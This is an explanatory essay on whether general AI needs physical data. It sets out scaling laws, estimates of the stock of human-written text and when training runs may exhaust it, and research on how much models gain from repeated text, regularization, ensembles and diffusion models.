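# Data limits and physical data collection on the way to general AI

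## What the claim says and how training data limits a model

Today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities from data. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. Several AI companies want to build general AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the breadth of a capable person instead of skill at one kind of task. Researchers disagree about what kind of data this would require and whether those data exist.

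The claim is that progress toward general AI requires far more robots, sensors and access to data. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes several scientists who lean this way, including Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Both now work on world models, which predict what will happen next in a scene, given an action. Liang (2026) attributes a similar view to Sergey Brin in *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language*. Others expect much less to change, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who thinks very powerful AI will probably resemble today's language models in form.

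### What "require" can mean

Some people mean that, in principle, no system could be generally intelligent without a body through which it senses and acts, however it learns. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats physical limits, metabolic energy use and the loop between sensing and moving as part of intelligence, but leaves open whether an AI without them lacks something or is merely a different kind of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan disagree in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026). They argue that a system needs grounding, a link between its symbols and the things they stand for, and that a body is only one way to get it. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls the question an active area of investigation.

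Even if the in-principle version is right, it does not imply a large increase in robots. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that AGI needs embodiment, but they define embodiment as engagement with "a physical or virtual environment" through sensing and movement, so a simulated body would qualify. They do think that only success in the real world would convince most researchers. Even if AGI needs a physical body, the conclusion that it needs many robots requires a further premise about how much experience a learner must have.

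That premise concerns today's methods, so the claim can also mean that current training techniques need physical data in bulk, even if some better technique would not. Whether the claim holds in this sense depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) write in *Will we run out of data?* that learning from interaction with the real world "will probably become necessary at some point" if models are to surpass human knowledge of it. Their examples include messages from users, sensor readings and experiments, so they don't only mean robots. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, likewise expect future agents to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, which can be software.

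Finally, the claim might be only that robots and sensors help. PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* suggests that machines acting in the physical world may be on a "more direct path" to AGI than software in a data center, which does not rule out slower paths. Supporting this version would require comparing what a developer gains per dollar spent on robots with the gain per dollar spent on text or digital practice tasks. An experiment in which robot data improve a model shows only that the data help, though it is easily mistaken for evidence that they are necessary.

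### What counts as general AI

Many definitions of general AI cover only work that a person could do at a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and has the interfaces of a person working virtually, such as video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves out motor skills and touch because its aim is to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

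*Physical AI* (2026) sets a higher target, called "physical AGI". Such a system would combine broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and would solve unfamiliar real-world problems in many domains about as well as capable humans do. Some older definitions leave it unclear whether physical work is included. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in METR's collection of definitions, refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", which may or may not include plumbing and nursing, depending on how one counts.

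Tan and Jaiswal anticipate the reply that navigation and motor control belong to robotics and not to AGI. They answer that the same reasoning could also exclude vision and language, until only abstract planning remained, and that decades of earlier AI research showed how much such abstraction hides. They add that even a planner needs physical knowledge, since it cannot choose a route without knowing about overhead clearance or how much weight a floor will bear. This is a good argument against a very thin definition of intelligence, but it works less well against the computer-work definition, which keeps vision and language because office work uses them. An engineer who designs a warehouse from a desk must know about floors and clearances but does not have to carry anything.

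A robot that learns by copying movements needs records of movement, and the dispute is over how many. For computer work, the dispute is over whether a model needs any physical data beyond what people have already written down, photographed and filmed.

### How a model learns from data

A language model takes in text as tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. The model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them, and training sets their values.

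Pretraining is the first and largest stage. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how training software gives the model part of an existing chunk of text and has it predict what comes next. The software then compares the prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference, a method called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct continuation is already in it, and one chunk yields many examples because the software can cut it at many points. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. The set's unique data is the tokens it contains, counted once however often the model sees them.

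In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error. It attempts a task inside an RL environment, the software that determines which actions it can take. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Because the model produces its own attempts, developers focus less on finding finished text and more on finding suitable tasks and graders that score the attempts correctly. Developers can also have a model write new training text, a form of synthetic data.

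### Why more parameters do not make up for missing data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its computing power. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and proposed this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token at the end of pretraining. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model sees. A, B, a and b are positive constants that the researchers fit to their training runs. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the added loss from having finite data.

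Computing power enters through a second rule:

C = 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes about four more operations, which gives the 6. Hoffmann and colleagues took the rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and checked it against detailed counts for six models, which came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's figure.

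With C fixed, a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best split is where a 1% increase in N would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D, or in symbols aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Since a and b turn out to be close, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For ten times the compute, the 2020 work had instead recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the tokens. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests.

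The published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and found that the reported formula fit them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made matters worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

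It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually had. The faulty constants implied about 70.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a size penalty of 0.082, a data penalty of 0.075 and a total loss of 1.974. The table shows the loss if a developer with far more compute has no more text and puts all the extra compute into parameters, and the loss if the developer finds enough new text to raise N and D by the same factor.

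| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss with data stuck at 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with parameters and data growing equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10× | 1.929 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 1.909 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 1.900 | 1.863 |
| No limit | 1.892 | 1.817 |

At ten times the compute, the shortage hardly matters. At a hundred times, the developer with enough text reaches a loss that no model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could reach, because the data penalty does not depend on model size, N. At a thousand times, the data-poor developer has removed about 47% of the avoidable loss, compared with about 71% for the developer with enough text. If model size and data grow equally, tokens must rise with the square root of compute, so a hundredfold budget requires ten times the data. Many developers need still more because they overtrain, using more tokens than is optimal for the compute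 so that the finished model is smaller and cheaper to run.

These figures are not reliable to the third decimal place. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still describes the Chinchilla method as widely used, but *Skaling* (2026) reports that a modified formula mostly predicts losses better. On one large grid of runs, the modified formula cut the error in extrapolating to more data from 1.98 to 0.88. However, the ceiling does not depend on the Chinchilla form. The 2020 formula combines N and D differently, but with unlimited parameters it also leaves a loss that depends only on D.

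Two limits of the law matter more for the larger question. The law assumes that nearly every token is new to the model, though *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a later variant for repeated text, in which each repetition counts for less. It also covers only text prediction in pretraining, so it has no term for RL, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean that a model can do someone's job.

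### Finite stocks, slow production and refused access

Developers can use robots and sensors to make new recordings, or get permission to use recordings that someone already holds. Neither adds to what people have already published, so it matters which kind of shortage a developer faces.

The supply of public human-written text is finite. Epoch AI, cited by Potter, estimates that it contains around 300 trillion tokens of usable quality. People could be paid to write more, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The questions here are when training will use up the existing supply, and how much longer it can last with repeated training on the same text, better filtering and machine-written text.

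Robot data are slow to produce, and Potter finds no public stock of them comparable to text. One common method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while its sensor readings and movements are recorded. This requires a robot and a worker for the whole recording, and Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the resulting data is useful for training. It is an open question how much data robots need and whether simulation or video of people at work could replace some of it. Weather records and laboratory results also take time to gather, so waiting for measurements might hold back even an AI that was improving AI.

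In other cases the data exist but someone refuses access. Villalobos and colleagues note that social media platforms and messaging apps hold vast amounts of text that search engines cannot reach. They call training on it a grave violation of users' privacy and expect legal challenges. Rival companies also control different parts of it, so a single training run is unlikely to include it all. Using this text would require settling who can give permission, at what price, and whether the text is good enough to be worth it.

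## How much human text exists and when training will have used it

Villalobos and colleagues put what they call the effective stock of human text at 300 trillion tokens. They first estimated how much text the web contains, then discounted what is too poor to train on, and then raised the result because a model can usefully read the same text more than once. The figure is therefore not a count of all text on the web or of unique text. Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, so the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower.

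### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so the researchers inferred the size of Google's index from word frequencies. They took a large sample of web text, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many pages Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample, and Google reports 250 million pages with that word, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The median estimate over the 100 words was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. That corresponds to about 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 per page. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers start from, has 75 billion unique addresses and about 130 trillion tokens.

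This method has two known problems, which could bias the estimate in opposite directions. The researchers queried Google through its interface for programmers, which returns about twice as many results as the ordinary search page, so the true index might be half as large as estimated. Their sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but according to one survey, the English share of the web is around 20%. Correcting for this would multiply the total by at most 2.25.

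The estimate for text that search engines cannot reach is much cruder. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. Villalobos and colleagues use the typical length of these to estimate that they amount to about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic, so if text is proportional to traffic, platforms of this kind hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same method gives 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit, which is public and served as a check. The researchers take the geometric mean of the four estimates, 760 trillion, and expect it to be right only to within a factor of ten.

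Messaging apps add over 1,000 trillion more tokens. (This calculation converts an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens when it should be about 7, but the error hardly matters at this level of precision.) Indexed and unindexed text together come to about 3,100 trillion tokens. The effective stock of 300 trillion leaves out unindexed text, mainly because of privacy and access problems. Including all of it would delay full use by only about a year and a half.

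### From raw text to usable text

Villalobos and colleagues allow for repetition by a factor of two to five. Dividing their estimate of 300 trillion tokens by that factor gives 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text, or roughly 12% to 29% of the indexed web. The rest of the indexed web is duplicated or not good enough. Anyone who plans to train on 300 trillion tokens of public text and then repeat them four times has therefore counted the repetition twice.

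Whether text is judged "good enough" depends on training methods, and that judgment has already changed once. In 2022 the same group forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text between 2023 and 2027, probably before 2026. They modeled high-quality text on the training sets then in use, which drew heavily on books, scientific papers and computer code, and assumed that these sources would have to supply 30% to 50% of any good training set. Because the supply of books and papers is limited, this assumption capped the total at about 9 trillion words.

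Two findings by other researchers moved the forecast's central date from 2024 to 2028. The first, that carefully filtered web text can train a better model than curated collections, raised the estimated stock of high-quality text about fivefold. The second, that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, accounts for the further factor of two to five. The 2022 paper had listed better extraction of good text from poor sources among the developments that could change its dates. A four-year shift within two years gives some reason to doubt the new date. But the shift came from a better understanding of which text is usable, and such revisions are limited because the stock of unique text would be only about three to nine times larger even if every indexed page were good enough.

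### Working out a date

Villalobos and colleagues projected the growth of training sets in two ways and weighted them equally. One extends the historical growth in dataset size. The other starts from expected growth in computing power and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio. In the median case, the projected dataset reaches the size of the stock of human text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

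The second projection is simple enough to redo by hand. Computing power is C = 6ND, and at 20 tokens per parameter N is D/20, so

C = 6D²/20, or D = √(20C/6)

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Putting this into the formula gives 41 trillion tokens, for a model with about 2 trillion parameters. Using all 300 trillion tokens of the effective stock would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, which is 54 times as much. Epoch AI finds that the computing power behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a 54-fold increase takes two and a half years. Since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the date comes out around the beginning of 2028. (Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure for the run that reaches the limit, 5 × 10^28 operations, because they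 expect the stock to have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then.)

If developers overtrain by a factor of five, using 100 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4's would need 91 trillion tokens, and a run of 5.4 × 10^27 operations would use the whole stock. That is only 11 times the computing power used to train Grok 4. Training runs grow that much in a year and a half, so the date moves to about the beginning of 2027. In the most extreme case that Villalobos and colleagues considered, overtraining by a factor of 100, developers would have used up the stock in 2025.

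A tenfold increase in the stock of text delays the date when training will have used it all by only about three years. At 20 tokens per parameter, the wait is 1.1 years if the stock is 100 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion, and 4.0 years if it is 1,000 trillion. Pablo Villalobos gave the same three-year figure to Nicola Jones for her feature in Nature, *The AI revolution is running out of data* (2024). Varying the growth rate within Epoch AI's range of fourfold to sixfold a year only moves the central estimate between 2.9 and 2.2 years.

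The calculation treats all of a run's computing power as pretraining, which is probably its weakest assumption. Developers now spend part of it on reinforcement learning, which uses little human text, so the date should be later.

### Sparse models

Many recent models are sparse, which could bring the date forward. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used to process a token are its active parameters, and the computation required depends on their number rather than the total. In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token.

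Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that sparse models need considerably more text than dense models, based on experiments published in January 2025 that compared the two. To make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, a model with one in eight parameters active needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needed about six times as many.

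The scaling law suggests why. The inactive parameters reduce the error that comes from having a finite model, and they add almost no computation. The remaining error comes mostly from having finite data, so moving some of the compute budget from parameters to tokens reduces the error further. If an inactive parameter were as useful as an active one, the model with one in eight parameters active would need roughly eight times the tokens per active parameter. The measured factor is three, which suggests that an inactive parameter is much less useful.

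For the same computing power, raising the number of tokens per active parameter sixfold increases the total number of tokens only by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of six. This is because training on more text leaves enough computing power for fewer active parameters.

Nesov also thinks that 20 tokens per parameter is too low a starting point, since Meta found in its Llama 3 report that about 40 was optimal for a larger dense model. Six times 40 is 240, and at that ratio a run of 4 × 10^27 operations, which he considered possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. The table applies his ratios to the same calculation as before.

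| Tokens per active parameter | Tokens needed at 5 × 10^26 operations | Operations that use 300 trillion tokens | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla) | 41 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 |
| 100 (overtrained by a factor of five) | 91 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| 120 (Nesov, one in eight active) | 100 trillion | 4.5 × 10^27 | 1.4 |
| 240 (Nesov, one in 32 active) | 141 trillion | 2.3 × 10^27 | 0.9 |

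The figure of 240 comes from multiplying results from two separate sets of experiments and applying them to runs far larger than either, so it is more of an educated guess than a measurement. Nesov says only that it "might well turn out to be optimal". The figure is also an estimate of the best ratio, and missing that ratio by a little does little harm. In the corrected Chinchilla formula for dense models, a developer who has half the ideal number of tokens and trains twice the parameters with the same compute ends up with only about 3% more avoidable loss. Nesov's argument is a good reason to expect developers to feel a shortage earlier than the 20-token calculation implies, but the shortage would at first be mild.

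### What developers have disclosed

Epoch AI's table of training sets allows a partial test. The last column below is calculated from the sizes and computing power in that table.

| Model | Developer and date | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 16 trillion | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 15 trillion | 400 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | Meta, April 2025 | 30 trillion | 100 |
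| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, July 2025 | 16 trillion | 500 |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI, August 2025 | 23 trillion | 700 |

Some of these entries are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for all three Llama 4 models, while Nesov gives 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. The Llama 4 models were also trained on images, so not all of their data is text.

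So far the trend fits the forecast. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and the largest training sets would have to grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year to reach 400 trillion in 2028. By April 2025 Alibaba had reached 36 trillion, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3. Epoch AI's own estimates of growth are higher, at a factor of 3.7 a year in this table and 2.7 a year for frontier models in a 2025 report. If computing power grew fivefold a year and the number of tokens per parameter stayed constant, training sets would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year. Both estimates exceed that, which suggests that developers have been raising the number of tokens per parameter.

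The 36 trillion tokens are equal to 12% of the effective stock, but the two figures are counted differently. The effective stock includes repetition. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) explains that Epoch AI counts each data point in a training set only once. 36 trillion is between a quarter and three fifths of the 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text that the estimate implies. That would be uncomfortably close to the limit if all of it were public text written by people, but a token count doesn't show how much of it was.

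Most of the sparse models in the table were trained with a far higher ratio of tokens to active parameters than even Nesov's. They could do this because their runs used only around a hundredth of Grok 4's computing power. If a run of Grok 4's size used 500 tokens per active parameter, as Kimi K2 did, it would need about 200 trillion tokens.

The companies with some of the largest training runs publish the least about their data. Villalobos and colleagues could find no dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Google's Gemini Ultra, and Jones reports that OpenAI did not disclose one for o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's table gives 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, but this figure appears to have been inferred from computing power and should not count as evidence that anyone has assembled that much text. The table has no entry for Grok 4 and stops in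 August 2025, so it cannot show whether the frontier models of 2026 are on the projected path.

### "Peak data"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another AI company, told a research conference that the field had reached "peak data" because there is only one internet. The phrase spread widely, but if it meant that training sets had stopped growing, it was wrong for at least one large developer. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, from September 2024, on 18 trillion tokens and its successor, seven months later, on twice as many.

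It holds up better as a claim about where developers would look for further gains. Jones's feature, published the same month, describes o1 as a shift away from pretraining on ever larger datasets and toward reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when the model is used. She also quotes Villalobos doubting that anyone at the large companies was panicking. Developers can turn to other methods well before a resource runs out if those methods have become a better investment.

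### What full use would and would not mean

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and says that frontier training runs could use the entire stock of public human text before 2030. But its emphasis has shifted to data as a whole, which it concludes will not run out by then because developers can add images, video, audio and synthetic data.

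The institute has become steadily more optimistic about images and video. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that including them would not significantly change the result. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that, together with audio, they could plausibly triple the available data, and the 2025 report says that they might multiply it by ten or more. These estimates depend on how many tokens of text an image is assumed to be worth. Villalobos and colleagues used 30, a compromise between an estimate of about three and the hundreds of tokens that image-reading software often produces. Nobody has shown that a model learns as much from 30 tokens' worth of picture as from 30 tokens of prose, and *AI in 2030* itself says that the extra data would have to improve useful abilities proportionately.

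The forecast estimates when a single training run would use all the public text worth using. Press coverage tended to make this sound more final than it was. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) said that systems like ChatGPT could soon run out of "what keeps making them smarter". People would keep writing after such a run, though the stock of public text grows by less than 10% a year, and publishers who block web crawlers could shrink the part that developers can reach.

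Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens could still improve its models by making them larger. The gain could match that of another hundredfold increase in computing power with unlimited text, but achieving it would take more than a hundredfold increase, with diminishing returns. They expect this approach to sustain progress for three to six years before a plateau, and think synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning will probably overcome the shortage before then, but say they cannot predict which will work.

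Reinforcement learning gives the clearest sign that training can use more computing power without a matching increase in human text. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 model started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts at them.

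## What a model gains from reading the same text again

Developers of the first large language models mostly trained them for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* with more than 400 training runs, on models from 10 million to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. This result is the source of the rule of thumb that four epochs are nearly as good as new text, and the basis for the allowance for repetition in the 300-trillion-token stock.

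To fit repetition into the scaling law, they replaced the number of tokens seen with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and 15 is roughly the value that fit the training runs. By this formula, four epochs are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen epochs are worth as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however often the text is repeated.

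The formula also wrongly implies that an extra epoch never makes a model worse. In some of the 2023 runs, including those with 44 epochs, the loss rose partway through training. A model that has seen the same passages too often starts to memorize them, and its predictions on new text get worse, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of these runs out when they fitted the formula, expecting that better settings could prevent the problem.

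### The value and cost of a repeated token

Later studies seemed to disagree about how much repetition is safe, partly because they compared repeated runs with different baselines. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compare each repeated run with two one-epoch runs of a model of the same size. The first uses the same unique text, so the difference shows how much the repeats added. The second uses as many tokens as the repeated run, all of them new, so the compute is equal and the difference shows how much the developer lost by not having new text.

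The first comparison gives the value of a repeated token:

value = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

D is the total number of tokens seen, or RU, and U_eq is the amount of new text that would have produced the same loss in one pass. Suppose a model reads the same one billion tokens four times and ends with the loss it would have had after one pass over 3.4 billion new tokens. The three billion repeated tokens then lowered the loss as much as 2.4 billion new ones would have, so the value is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

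Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated web text for models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter. In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Over eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth an average of about 0.65 new tokens at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less at 5.

The second comparison gives the cost:

ΔL = 0.0203 z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

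ΔL is the added loss in bits per byte, which is roughly how many more bits a file compressor using the model's predictions would need for each byte of text. N is the number of parameters, so z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. The exponent is close to one, so ΔL roughly doubles when the number of extra epochs is doubled, the model size is doubled, or the amount of unique text is halved.

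Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7(D/N)^0.24

The gain from rereading text rises with the number of tokens per parameter because, as that ratio grows, the harm from repeating text shrinks faster than the benefit of new text does. Model size by itself makes almost no difference.

A model with 300 million parameters that trains for four epochs on 6 billion unique tokens has 20 unique tokens per parameter and three extra epochs. So z is 3/20, or 0.15, and the penalty for repetition is about 0.003 bits per byte, only slightly more than 0.002, the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong counted as measurable. The model sees 24 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter, which puts the critical count near 8. Further repetition would also raise the number of tokens per parameter, so the run would reach its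 critical count between nine and ten epochs. With only 600 million unique tokens, the penalty after four epochs would be about twelve times as large, 0.03 bits per byte, and the run would already be close to its critical count.

### When more compute makes the model worse

Chai and Xiong's fitted formulas imply that, with a fixed amount of unique text, extra compute raises the loss beyond a certain point. The lowest loss comes at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for one billion. Up to that point, increasing model size and epochs together works best. Past it, increasing either one raises z, which adds more to the loss than the larger model or extra epochs take away.

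This is a prediction from fitted curves, but a separate set of runs supports it. Chai and Xiong trained eight models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to fewer than four at 2 billion, and training for 32 epochs left the two largest models worse than training for one. When they instead increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near four at every size. Developers therefore need to reduce repetition for larger models only when the supply of text does not grow with model size.

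The prediction covers only runs with at least five tokens per parameter. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) looked beyond that range after training hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The simplest version of their law takes the Chinchilla loss formula, counts every repeated token as new, and adds a penalty of P(R − 1)N/U, which is a constant times Chai and Xiong's z. In the full version, the penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats, so with enough compute, the best choice is a much larger model trained for fewer epochs.

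Lovelace and colleagues tested the two laws by training the model that each identifies as best for a given budget. The 2023 law, from Muennighoff and colleagues, favors smaller models and more epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, it gives 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while the new law gives 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The first model reached a perplexity of 19.3 and the second reached 17.7. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants used in 2023, which came from another group's runs and fit the 2023 single-epoch runs poorly. With refitted constants, the two analyses agree.

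The harm from extra compute also depends on weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters slightly toward zero at each training step and so makes memorizing harder. Raising it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty P by about 70%. The table shows the perplexity that Lovelace and colleagues measured with 250 million unique tokens, using the model size and number of epochs that their law gives for each setting.

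| Operations | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 23.4 (350 million parameters, 6 epochs) | 22.9 (350 million, 6 epochs) |
| 5 × 10^18 | 22.9 (700 million, 5 epochs) | 21.7 (550 million, 6 epochs) |
| 10^19 | 23.1 (3 billion, 2 epochs) | 20.3 (1 billion, 6 epochs) |

The last doubling of compute made the model slightly worse with the usual weight decay but still improved it with strong weight decay. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay at all, so the point where extra compute starts to do harm in their work is partly a result of how they trained their models. However, strong weight decay raises the loss of models trained on their text only once.

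### Regularization and ensembles

Weight decay is one form of regularization, a group of methods that discourage memorizing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how much these methods could help models learn from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the largest model did worse than one less than half its size. With weight decay about 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Matching the largest of these models with standard settings would have taken 2.09 times as much text.

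Kim and colleagues improved on this with an ensemble. They trained several models separately on the same text, each with a different random start and data order, and averaged their predictions. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each together matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size, so 3.75 better reflects what they achieved. The standard recipe also repeats its text, so these gains come on top of the gain from repetition.

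Running several models instead of one is expensive, but a developer can get most of the benefit from a single small model. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, mixed it with the original text, and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, given 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model given 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. That probably overstates the benefit of repetition and ensembling, because the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text was alone enough to raise the 4-billion-token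 result from 30.6% to 34.5%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added another form of regularization to strong weight decay. Besides its normal training, the model has to predict the next token from a copy of the text in which some earlier tokens are hidden. From experiments on models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, again assuming infinitely large models. In the largest model they trained, on 100 million tokens, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The most striking benchmark result was a rise from 45% to 55% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, but I would not read much into it because guessing gets 50%.

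### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. The main kind of diffusion language model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change with each epoch, so the model makes different predictions from the same passage.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that diffusion models gain much more from heavy repetition than autoregressive models do. A diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 500 million unique tokens, performed about as well as an autoregressive model of the same size trained on 1.5 billion. When they trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one billion tokens for 96 epochs, even the smallest diffusion model outperformed every autoregressive one. They also trained two 1.7-billion-parameter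 models, one of each kind, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model scored higher on coding tests. But diffusion models need considerably more compute, both in training and in use, and autoregressive models still perform better when new text is plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) also reports an advantage for diffusion models on repeated text.

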